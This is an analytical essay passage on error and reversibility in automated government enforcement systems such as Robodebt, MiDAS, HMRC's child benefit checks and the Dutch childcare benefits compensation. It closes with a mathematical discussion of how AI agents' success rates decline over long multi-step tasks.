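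The Allegheny studies are the strongest evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green mentions the study of the faulty scores as an exception, and he accepts that better design could help, such as asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's. The weak evidence of automation bias among experts also counts against a sweeping version of his claim. But the successful screeners had independent evidence, experience and time, which a law that only requires a human decision does not provide.

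None of this answers Green's second argument, which would apply even if reviewers caught every error. He believes that some tools, including police facial recognition, are unjust even when accurate, and that effective oversight would make them harder to oppose. The campaign group behind *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) takes the same view of face recognition. Anyone who thinks an accurate tool can be legitimate will find this less persuasive. It is also hard to know how often a promise of human review changes a government's decision to adopt a tool. Australia removed people from the process when it introduced Robodebt, so governments do not always need that reassurance.

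Green would still allow human reviewers, but he proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Allegheny County could not have used the studies of its own screeners as evidence that oversight works, because those studies depended on data from after the launch. It would have needed to run a trial first, in which some screeners saw the scores and others did not. To measure whether screeners caught errors, the trial would also have needed scores that the researchers knew were wrong, which is hard to justify when a child may be in danger. Researchers could use old cases instead, but people may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

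## Do other automated enforcement systems show the same pattern?

Robodebt and the childcare benefits affair are famous because they went so badly wrong, so they may not be typical. In three other systems, people could also lose money over a suspicion before anyone had properly checked it. The systems differ in how long mistakes lasted and how many were corrected at later stages.

| | Michigan: unemployment benefits | United Kingdom: child benefit | Australia: job seekers' benefits |
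|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Discrepancy in wage or claim records | Flight records that suggest a long absence | Contractor's report of a missed obligation |
| What followed | Automatic fraud finding and penalty | Immediate suspension of payments | Immediate suspension in the last phase, then automatic cancellation after a third confirmed failure |
| Measured errors | 93% of automatic findings were wrong | 61% of suspended families were eligible | Officials rejected 27% of reported failures; 985 cancellations were unlawful |
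| Who noticed | Reporters and state auditors | Families, reporters and members of parliament | Outside lawyers |
| Time until it stopped | 22 months | About 3 months | 27 months |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, it also made the final decision that a person had committed fraud in more than 20,000 cases, with no employee reviewing the file. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a person accused of receiving $2,000 too much could owe $10,000. It collected these debts from wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

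Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* traces many of the false findings to a data-import fault that often left the program without the information it needed to judge a case. People could have pointed this out on appeal, but according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the agency's notices in 2014 were so poor that many missed the deadline. Only 8% of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so this figure alone would be a poor measure of accuracy, but the state also reviewed the automatic findings itself and found almost the same error rate.

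After that review, Congressman Sander Levin told Michigan Public (2016) that the state should also look at the other cases, about 28,000 of which had involved staff in some way. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of these by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Almost half of the reviewed findings were therefore wrong even with some human involvement. These figures don't show that employees halved the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random and staff may have received a different kind of case.

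The main reason is familiar from Robodebt. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's quarterly wages.

The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, which may be too high. If the remaining staff cases were wrong at the same rate as the reviewed ones, the two groups together would contain about 32,000 wrong findings or slightly more. The state settled a class action for $20 million in autumn 2022, seven years after it stopped the automatic findings.

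### Child benefit and flight records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to qualify, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot to find them. The Home Office, the interior ministry, checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline records and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

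The records show who planned to fly, and some of those people never did. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who didn't fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out and came home by ferry or train also appeared to have stayed abroad. So did people in Northern Ireland who returned through Dublin and drove across the border.

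HMRC knew about some of these weaknesses. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that a person was still working in the UK, and dropped 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC immediately suspended the other 3,656 payments and asked the claimants for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 61% of these claimants were ineligible. HMRC judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives, although the other 1,411 claimants had wrongly lost their payments, at least for a time.

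Experienced staff were not available in time for the full launch in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check was too difficult for them. It also sent a form with 73 questions to people who had travelled to most European countries. The flight search now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended 23,794 payments.

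HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that about 14,400 of these families were eligible and 9,300 were not (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90%) were eligible.

Dropping the payroll check explains only part of this. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October, the check cleared 5,327 families. Of the other cases with a decision by April 2026, 8,829 were eligible and 9,010 were not. With the check in place from the start, HMRC would still have stopped paying nearly 9,000 eligible families, because it suspended payments before asking any questions.

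Both totals are somewhat uncertain. From late October HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so a few ineligible people may have passed as eligible. But HMRC also stopped paying people who didn't reply. As with Robodebt, some of them may not have received the letter or may have given up on the form.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that employees, not software, made each decision to suspend. Their involvement gave families little protection because they decided at the start of each enquiry, before the family had sent any evidence.

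The mistakes came to light quickly because people called HMRC. It handled 132 calls about the exercise in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Formal complaints about child benefit checks did not increase, so complaints alone would not have revealed the problem. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October and had settled 76% of the eligible ones by mid-November. Robodebt took more than four years to end. One likely reason is that HMRC, unlike Robodebt's administrators, could fix its process without conceding that the whole scheme was unlawful.

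HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 in a different order. Staff now look at payroll records first, the travel data include ferries and trains, and families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases and found the claimant ineligible in almost half of them. That share may rise, because eligible families tend to settle their cases sooner. In the first launch, the share was 8% among cases closed by December and 39% in the end.

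The flag may therefore still be wrong about half the time. But families who answer the letter now keep their income while HMRC investigates, so a false positive does much less harm.

### Australia's penalties for job seekers

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes people on benefits who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs. For most of them, a contractor called an employment services provider sets these tasks and records a demerit for each one missed without a valid reason. After five demerits, officials at Services Australia, the benefits agency, assess whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone they find capable enters the "Penalty Zone", where a first failure costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person's benefits are cancelled and they go at least four weeks without payments.

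This pipeline does correct many early errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives these figures:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Department's review of failures recorded by providers, July 2022 to July 2024 | Removed 17% to 19% |
| Assessment after five demerits (3,820 people, July to September 2024) | Found 51% unable to meet their requirements and erased their demerits |
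| Investigation of failures in the Penalty Zone (18,170 cases, April 2022 to July 2024) | Rejected 27% after talking to the job seeker |

The officials could correct these mistakes because they spoke to the person and heard things not in the provider's file. New information was the main reason for finding someone unable to meet the requirements. In the Penalty Zone, the person had done nothing wrong or had not received proper notice in only 7% of the rejected failures. More often the person had been ill (21%) or had confused one requirement with another (21%).

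Such corrections depend on how well people can explain themselves to a stranger over the phone. They also come late, because in the Penalty Zone a reported failure stops the payment immediately. The 27% therefore represents about 4,900 cases in which someone lost income, at least briefly, over a reported failure that officials then rejected.

The last stage had a different fault. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", which obliged officials to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. Nobody updated the computer system, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a third failure. It made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused them in July 2024.

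The department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew about the automatic step, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), routine quality checks also missed the problem because both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Outside lawyers raised it after 17 months, while advising on another matter. The department then took almost ten more months to stop the automatic cancellations, although it had draft legal advice by March 2024.

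A careful official might also have made some of the unlawful cancellations. The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments under a lawful decision. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, at an average of about A$1,440 each, so by its own assessment about two thirds of them should not have lost their payments. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the people using the service. The Ombudsman's figures don't show why, though people who face language barriers or have little trust in officials may find it harder to argue their case.

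In 2020 and 2021 the department found two programming faults that had kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone too long. Its corrections introduced a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

On 26 October 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two other penalties that it had paused, according to its *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*. Cancellations for repeated failures remain on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of the department, expects them to return in early 2027, once people make the key decisions.

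Automating only the enforcement stage can also multiply an error. Revenue NSW, which collects fines and other debts for the state of New South Wales, issues garnishee orders that take money from people's bank accounts or wages. It issued 6,905 in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, about 220 times as many. IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards* reports that the state's ombudsman found that the process was unlawful until March 2019. The finding is about how the agency took the money and doesn't show how many of the people owed it.

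### Why scandals cannot give a failure rate

Inquiries and audits usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they are subject to selection bias. They can show in detail how an error escalated, but not how often this happens, because they leave out the systems that caused no trouble.

Suppose a country has 200 automated enforcement systems, ten of which fail badly, and inquiries examine five of those ten. Someone who reads only the inquiries will see a failure every time, although the true rate is 5%. All five systems may also have penalized people before checking the facts, but if 150 of the 200 systems do that and it doesn't affect the risk, five randomly chosen failures would all share that feature by chance about a quarter of the time (0.75^5 ≈ 0.24).

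The same bias can hide failures. About half of the people investigated in HMRC's other child benefit checks turn out to be eligible, as did about 60% in its former tax credit checks. HMRC also said that it usually suspended payments at once in similar small exercises. Eligible families may therefore have been losing money for years, in numbers too small to attract attention. The 2024 pilot suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families and was considered a success until the larger launch went wrong.

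A count of scandals would also miss systems that governments abandon early. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, but dropped it after a live trial in 2023 because it treated some groups unfairly and worked no better than the existing process. The case is evidence that a trial can stop a faulty flag before it leads to many sanctions.

Finding out how often automated enforcement systems show this pattern would require a list of all such systems, drawn up before anyone knew which had failed. For each system, researchers would need to know how many people the agency flagged, investigated, sanctioned and later cleared, and how long the corrections took. The Dutch student finance agency's checks on grants for students living away from home show why it is useful to measure each stage separately. Auditors measured disparities between groups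 in the risk score, the officials' manual selection and the home visits, instead of looking only at who lost a grant.

Agencies often don't have these figures. HMRC could not say how long it took on average to restore a payment. The Australian department could not say how many of the providers' decisions job seekers had challenged, or how complaints about providers had ended.

Even complete records of appeals would not be enough to measure how many sanctions were wrong, because many people who are wrongly sanctioned never appeal. Independent officials would have to re-decide a random sample of sanctions from scratch, including those against people who never replied. If about 10% of sanctions were wrong, a sample of roughly 900 would measure that share to within two percentage points.

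Measuring how often whole systems fail is harder, because there are far fewer systems than cases. If researchers examined 100 randomly chosen systems and found no serious failures, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as 3%.

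## When does a wrong decision become hard or impossible to undo?

How reversible a decision is depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier situation, how much money and time that takes, and whether anyone finds out that the decision was wrong. Within a few months, HMRC could restart most of the child benefit payments it had wrongly stopped. But a Dutch family that lost its home over a childcare debt could not simply move back in when the government admitted its mistake years later.

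To undo a wrong decision, someone has to notice it, and its effects have to be reversible. A landlord who charges a tenant twice for the same month can return the money in a minute, but only if one of them notices. If a demolition crew knocks down the wrong house, the mistake is obvious right away, but nobody can restore the house.

### How a mistake becomes harder to undo

A wrong record is easiest to correct while only one office has it. The Dutch researchers Arjan Widlak and Rik Peeters studied administrative errors in government databases that pass data to one another. They describe a burden of correction, which is the work a person must do to get an error removed, and a burden of consequence, which is what the person suffers from the error. Linked databases increase both burdens, because an error spreads automatically but the person must go from office to office to have it corrected.

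Suppose a town hall wrongly records that a woman has moved abroad. Her health insurer ends her policy, and the tax office stops her benefits and demands some of them back. When the town hall corrects her address, the other offices may receive the new address automatically, but the cancelled policy and the debt remain because each is a separate decision with its own appeal form and deadline. If ten offices have acted on the error and each has a 90% chance of putting everything right, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%.

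There is little research on how heavy this burden is in practice. *That's where the hunt for the correction begins*, a study of people's experiences of administrative errors, notes that most work on bureaucratic burdens covers routine dealings rather than what happens when something goes wrong. A research summary from Universiteit Leiden links complex programmes to more administrative errors but leaves open whether technology can reduce the burden.

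In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials shared the details of people labelled as fraudsters with other government departments, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. The tax administration deleted almost none of the entries in its signals database, so a person's name was unlikely to be cleared everywhere else.

Money is harder to pay back once someone has spent it, and in the Netherlands a demand to repay a benefit can arrive years after a family has used it for rent or childcare. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted nearly 23 million such demands to 7 million households between 2012 and 2017, and 616,000 households received four or more at the same time. Most of these demands were probably ordinary adjustments, but they left many families with little money to cover a wrong one. If a wrong demand for €3,000 makes a family miss its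 rent and lose its flat, a refund three years later won't get the flat back.

The effects on families are the hardest to reverse. Dutch News reports that social workers removed over 1,600 children from parents caught up in the childcare benefits affair. Some of these families may have had other serious problems, so this number doesn't show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the debts. A government letter, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), acknowledges that these families faced a series of state interventions, starting with the unjustified demands for repayment.

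One couple's daughters, aged 12 and 13, recently came home from foster care, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The family is together again but cannot get back the time they spent apart. The government had promised to reassess the files on all the removals, but EenVandaag reported in September 2026 that the government would not do so for now. Without a review, other families may never learn whether the decision to take their children was wrong.

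The children may at least receive compensation. In a case brought by the children of one affected parent, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. The court published the ruling on 25 November 2026, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The ruling concerns one family, so other children may still have to prove their own losses.

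### What people got back after Robodebt

The simplest part of repairing Robodebt was cancelling the averaged debts and refunding the roughly A$751 million the government had collected. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values the first class-action settlement, reached in 2020, at A$1.8 billion. Most of that seems to be money the government was never entitled to, since it had raised about A$1.76 billion in averaged debts. Only about A$112 million was paid out in settlement payments in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. LSJ's *Historic 475m robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme* describes the first settlement as repayments and interest, which would leave nothing for lost homes or illness.

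The first settlement also came before the Royal Commission had revealed what officials knew about the law. The recipients' lawyers appealed in September 2024. The second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, provides another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the earlier payments. People therefore could not get this money until they discovered that their debts were wrong and that officials had received warnings about the scheme's legality.

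Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who failed to register for the new settlement by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to compensation, though the administrators later accepted registrations until 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to the broadcaster SBS, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. The government had raised averaged debts against 433,000 people. The number entitled to register may not be exactly the same, but a large majority of the people with averaged debts will probably receive nothing more.

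Some people may have decided that a claim wasn't worth the trouble, and others may never have seen the notice, which Services Australia sent by post, email or text message, or to an online inbox. People who didn't register get nothing from the settlement, much as people who didn't reply under Robodebt could be given a debt. A deadline makes it possible to divide a fixed sum, but it leaves out people who are hard to reach, and they were also among the most exposed to the original error.

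People who registered can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028. Someone with a wrong debt from 2016 may wait 12 years for compensation based on their own losses.

The second settlement also includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Together, the two settlements will cost about A$660 million on top of the refunds, or 88 cents for every dollar the government wrongly collected.

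Compensation for a wrong decision can affect later decisions about the same person. In September 2026 the Australian government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Services Australia nevertheless told recipients in October to report changes in their bank balances and assets, because these could affect their benefits. A person who saves the compensation might therefore receive less support later. Dutch parents who have moved abroad face a similar risk, because their new country may count the compensation as income or wealth and the Dutch government cannot prevent this.

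### The Dutch compensation scheme

When the Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate parents, it expected a few thousand victims. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753. Each receives at least €30,000, and parents who lost more can apply for additional damages.

A quick test first decided who would get the €30,000, and a full assessment followed. The government's answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), show how the stages worked:

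| Stage | Result by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quick first test | Rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims |
| Full assessment | Almost 70,000 parents received a decision |
| Objection to the full assessment | 92 more parents recognised; 8,703 objections still open |
| Additional damages | About 19,000 applications, of which 3,300 were complete |
| Court-imposed deadlines for decisions | Officials missed 14,083 of 17,937 |

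The first test rejected about a third of the parents whom the government eventually recognised. These rejections could be reversed because everyone who applied could have a full assessment, but the parents lost time.

The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government had made €11.6 billion available. Just over €1.7 billion of the spending was basic compensation, which averaged about €40,400 per parent after the full assessment. At the start of 2025, the recovery organisation employed the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number.

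Delay has been the scheme's most persistent problem. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) estimates that the original route for additional damages would have taken another ten to twenty years. Parents now choose between an online service run by the ministry and a foundation called SGH, which calculates damages from a parent's own story.

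The government wants to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675. Four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as the online service, which can make an offer within a month. Many of them had spent years sending documents to an office that did not believe them, so they may value a conversation more than speed.

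Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can request an individual calculation, and must show that the childcare debt caused each loss and how large it was. Requiring this proof is reasonable for large claims, but families must again produce old records, some of which they may have lost along with a home or a business.

### Did the scheme compensate people who were not victims?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the operation and on internal emails and memos. The payments to these parents, at €30,000 or more each, would total at least €600 million.

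The dispute is about the letters that the tax administration normally sent a parent before stopping an allowance: a request for information, a reminder and a final "stop letter". If the administration had stopped the money without giving the parent a chance to respond, the recovery organisation could conclude that officials had been biased and recognise the parent as a victim. For years, the organisation's staff believed that the records of old letters were incomplete. When a parent said that no letter had come and the staff had no copy, they accepted the parent's account.

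Robodebt's officials counted missing evidence against the person, whereas the Dutch recovery organisation counted it in the person's favour. The Dutch rule was fairer after what had happened to these families, but it could still misclassify people, because a letter might have been sent even if the staff had no copy of it.

The records did exist. In July, Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge of the recovery, confirmed in answers to parliament that staff had expressed doubts before 2024 about the generous policy and about the idea that so many letters had gone missing (Palmen, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)*). Managers judged these warnings against the existing policy and usually reaffirmed it. In summer 2024, a specific tip about the records led government auditors to investigate, and their results reached parliament in February 2026. NRC's sources went further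 and said that the responsible politicians knew about the records and blocked their use.

Palmen rejects the figure of 20,000. She argues that the records show a standard letter went out but not everything that happened afterwards, since some parents handed in documents at a counter where staff did not always register them properly. She adds that a missing letter was one possible sign of bias rather than a separate ground for compensation, and that the same parent might also qualify because of an unjustified fraud label or the harsh repayment rule.

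These are good reasons not to treat 20,000 as an established number, but they don't show that it is wrong. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings when the newspaper first asked. By Palmen's own account, the policy before 2024 was to recognise parents as victims when the letter was missing, so in practice a missing letter may often have decided the case. Palmen also thinks it unlikely that large numbers of replies to the mass mailings disappeared, and reports that 87% of parents responded to the first letter or the reminder. About 34,000 parents qualified for at least one year because of bias. NRC's figure would mean that nearly 60% of them should not have received compensation at all. That error rate would be very high but not impossible.

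Nobody can settle the question from existing data, because the recovery organisation didn't systematically record why it had found bias. The auditors looked up the letters of 130 recognised parents, but their task didn't include judging whether those parents were victims. Palmen refuses to reassess everyone, since that would cause great unrest and break a promise that recognised parents could keep their money. Reassessing a random sample of about 400 parents, with a guarantee that none would lose anything, would be less disruptive and would measure the share of mistakes to within five percentage points.

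The answer would also affect how to interpret the scheme's other error rate. If the full assessment was too generous, the quick test may have correctly rejected some of the 14,805 parents it seemed to have missed.

### The value of waiting

If a mistake will be hard to reverse, it can be worth checking or waiting for more information before acting. Suppose an office recovers debts by taking people's cars. It is right about the debt 80% of the time, and gains 10 each time it is right. If it is wrong and has sold the car, the mistake costs 100. If it has only clamped the car, it can remove the clamp, and the mistake costs 5.

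Selling at once has an expected result of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Suppose a check subtracts 1 from every result, catches 90% of the mistakes and never stops a correct action. Mistakes then remain in only 2% of cases, so the expected result rises to 8 − 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 5. With clamping, the same check lowers the expected result from 7 to 6.9, because preventing mistakes adds only 0.9.

| | Act at once | Check first |
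|---|---|---|
| Permanent mistake (cost 100) | −12 | 5 |
| Reversible mistake (cost 5) | 7 | 6.9 |
| Reversible, but 1% of mistakes go unnoticed | 6.81 | 6.88 |

The last row assumes that an unnoticed mistake does as much harm as a permanent one, for example because the owner never gets the car back. The check then becomes worthwhile even if only one mistake in a hundred goes unnoticed. An agency that skips checks because people can appeal is therefore relying on nearly everyone to notice the error and appeal successfully, and few of the people affected by Robodebt were in a position to do that. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent about to delete a file.

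When better information may arrive, an irreversible act has an extra drawback, because it takes away the chance to use that information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this general point in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop land in its natural state. People who leave the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but building on it now is hard to reverse.

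Waiting can be the right choice even when acting at once looks profitable. If selling a car by mistake cost 30 instead of 100, selling at once would have an expected result of 2. An official who asked only whether that result was positive would sell immediately, even though checking first would give an expected 6.4.

### When waiting does harm

The example assumes that the gain stays the same while the office checks. If the car loses value in the meantime, checking becomes less attractive. When mistakes are permanent, the office can always leave the car alone, for a result of zero. Checking beats this only if the delay reduces the gain of 10 by less than 6.25.

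In other decisions, waiting can do permanent harm. A social worker who removes a child by mistake may damage the family for good, but one who waits for more evidence may leave a child in danger. Neither choice keeps every option open, so whether to wait depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad its effects would be.

The Dutch government faced a milder version of this problem when it designed its compensation. It chose to pay quickly rather than investigate every parent thoroughly first, which would have made families in debt wait even longer. It also promised not to take the money back, so wrong payments were irreversible by design. There is a good argument for that choice, since another wrongful refusal could keep a family in poverty, while a mistaken payment costs the state €30,000 or more.

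Still, NRC found that the failure to act on the internal warnings had delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Wrongly recognised parents can also apply for additional damages, so they may be in the same queue as the families who lost the most.

In September, Ceulemans (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie* that the government immediately stop paying compensation on unchecked claims. A check on new payments could shorten the queue if it quickly removed unfounded claims. But if it were as slow as the scheme's other procedures, families who have already waited years would wait longer. Palmen is considering a narrower use of the letter records, to prevent people from receiving one payment after another under the follow-up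 schemes.

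## Does an AI agent's chance of success fall exponentially with the number of steps?

Government pipelines have only a few stages, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a single run. It would then have many chances to make a mistake, even if its mistakes never affected one another.

### The simple model

The earlier calculation for a ten-stage pipeline works for any number of steps. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and the task succeeds only if every step is right, the chance of completing n steps is

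(1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point.

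The formula is popular because it needs only one number. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026), for example, uses it to explain why agents that are good at each step can still do badly: four tool calls at 90% accuracy each give a success rate of about 66%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the agent never recovers from one.

Whether errors are independent greatly affects how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts a ten-step task 100 times, gets each step right in 90 of the attempts, and fails the task if it makes any error. If the errors fall at random, about 35 attempts will succeed. If the same ten attempts contain all the errors, 90 will succeed, and if every attempt contains exactly one error, none will succeed.

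Recovery can change the result just as much. If an agent immediately catches 80% of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. The decline is slower but still exponential. If the agent can also repair old mistakes, the decline can stop. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of getting back at each step. It will have about a 91% chance of being on track after 100 steps, and the same chance after 1,000, because recoveries balance new mistakes.

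Recovery works only for mistakes that the agent can undo. If the agent also has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, it has a 90% chance of avoiding this for 100 steps but only a 37% chance for 1,000 steps. For an agent that is good at recovering, the exponential decline over a long run therefore comes from irreversible errors. Current agents may not be that good at recovering, since about 70% of the faulty runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* never recovered.

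### LeCun's argument against language models

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that current language models were doomed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

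The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how large e is and whether it stays constant. Most tokens carry little risk of error, because grammar or the previous words largely determine them. A model can also sometimes recover from a wrong token by writing that its last line was wrong and trying again, so LeCun's e should cover only mistakes from which the model doesn't recover.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each calculation started from the previous result. With 24 steps, the model got the whole chain right in 697 of 800 runs, or 87%. These answers took roughly 3,500 tokens. If each token had carried even a 0.1% risk of ruining the answer, only about 3% of the runs would have succeeded. The formula could still hold if e were about 0.004% per token, but at that rate it no longer implies that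 language models are doomed, only that very long answers need very low error rates.

### When one mistake leads to more

A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of what an expert did. If a program learns to steer from records of good drivers, those records mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. When the program makes a small error and the car drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation the records hardly cover, so the program is likely to make another error.

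Suppose the program has to act T times and has a probability ε of making a mistake in a familiar situation. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the program would make εT mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T wrong steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most

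ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

With a 0.1% error rate, this limit allows up to about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the limit. If mistakes had no effect on one another, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell's own limit is εT², which is looser because it requires only that the error rate averages ε over the whole task. An early first mistake does more damage than a late one.

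A program with a 0.1% error rate completes 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, regardless of what happens after a first mistake. The quadratic result describes how much can go wrong in the other 10% of runs, not the chance of success, and it is a worst case. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that the damage can be kept proportional to T if the expert also demonstrates what to do in the situations the program gets itself into and it is possible to recover from a mistake quickly.

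Language models have a similar problem, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made later, even though the steps were no harder.

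Larger models were also prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. It may therefore matter less for agents in late 2026, most of which reason this way. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy fell over long runs when the record contained no errors, so the error rate per step was not constant even before the first mistake.

### The half-life of an AI agent

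It is often unclear what counts as a step. One agent may write a program in a single action, while another needs thirty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

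Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing (a constant hazard rate) for every minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work, since it has to get through both days without failing.

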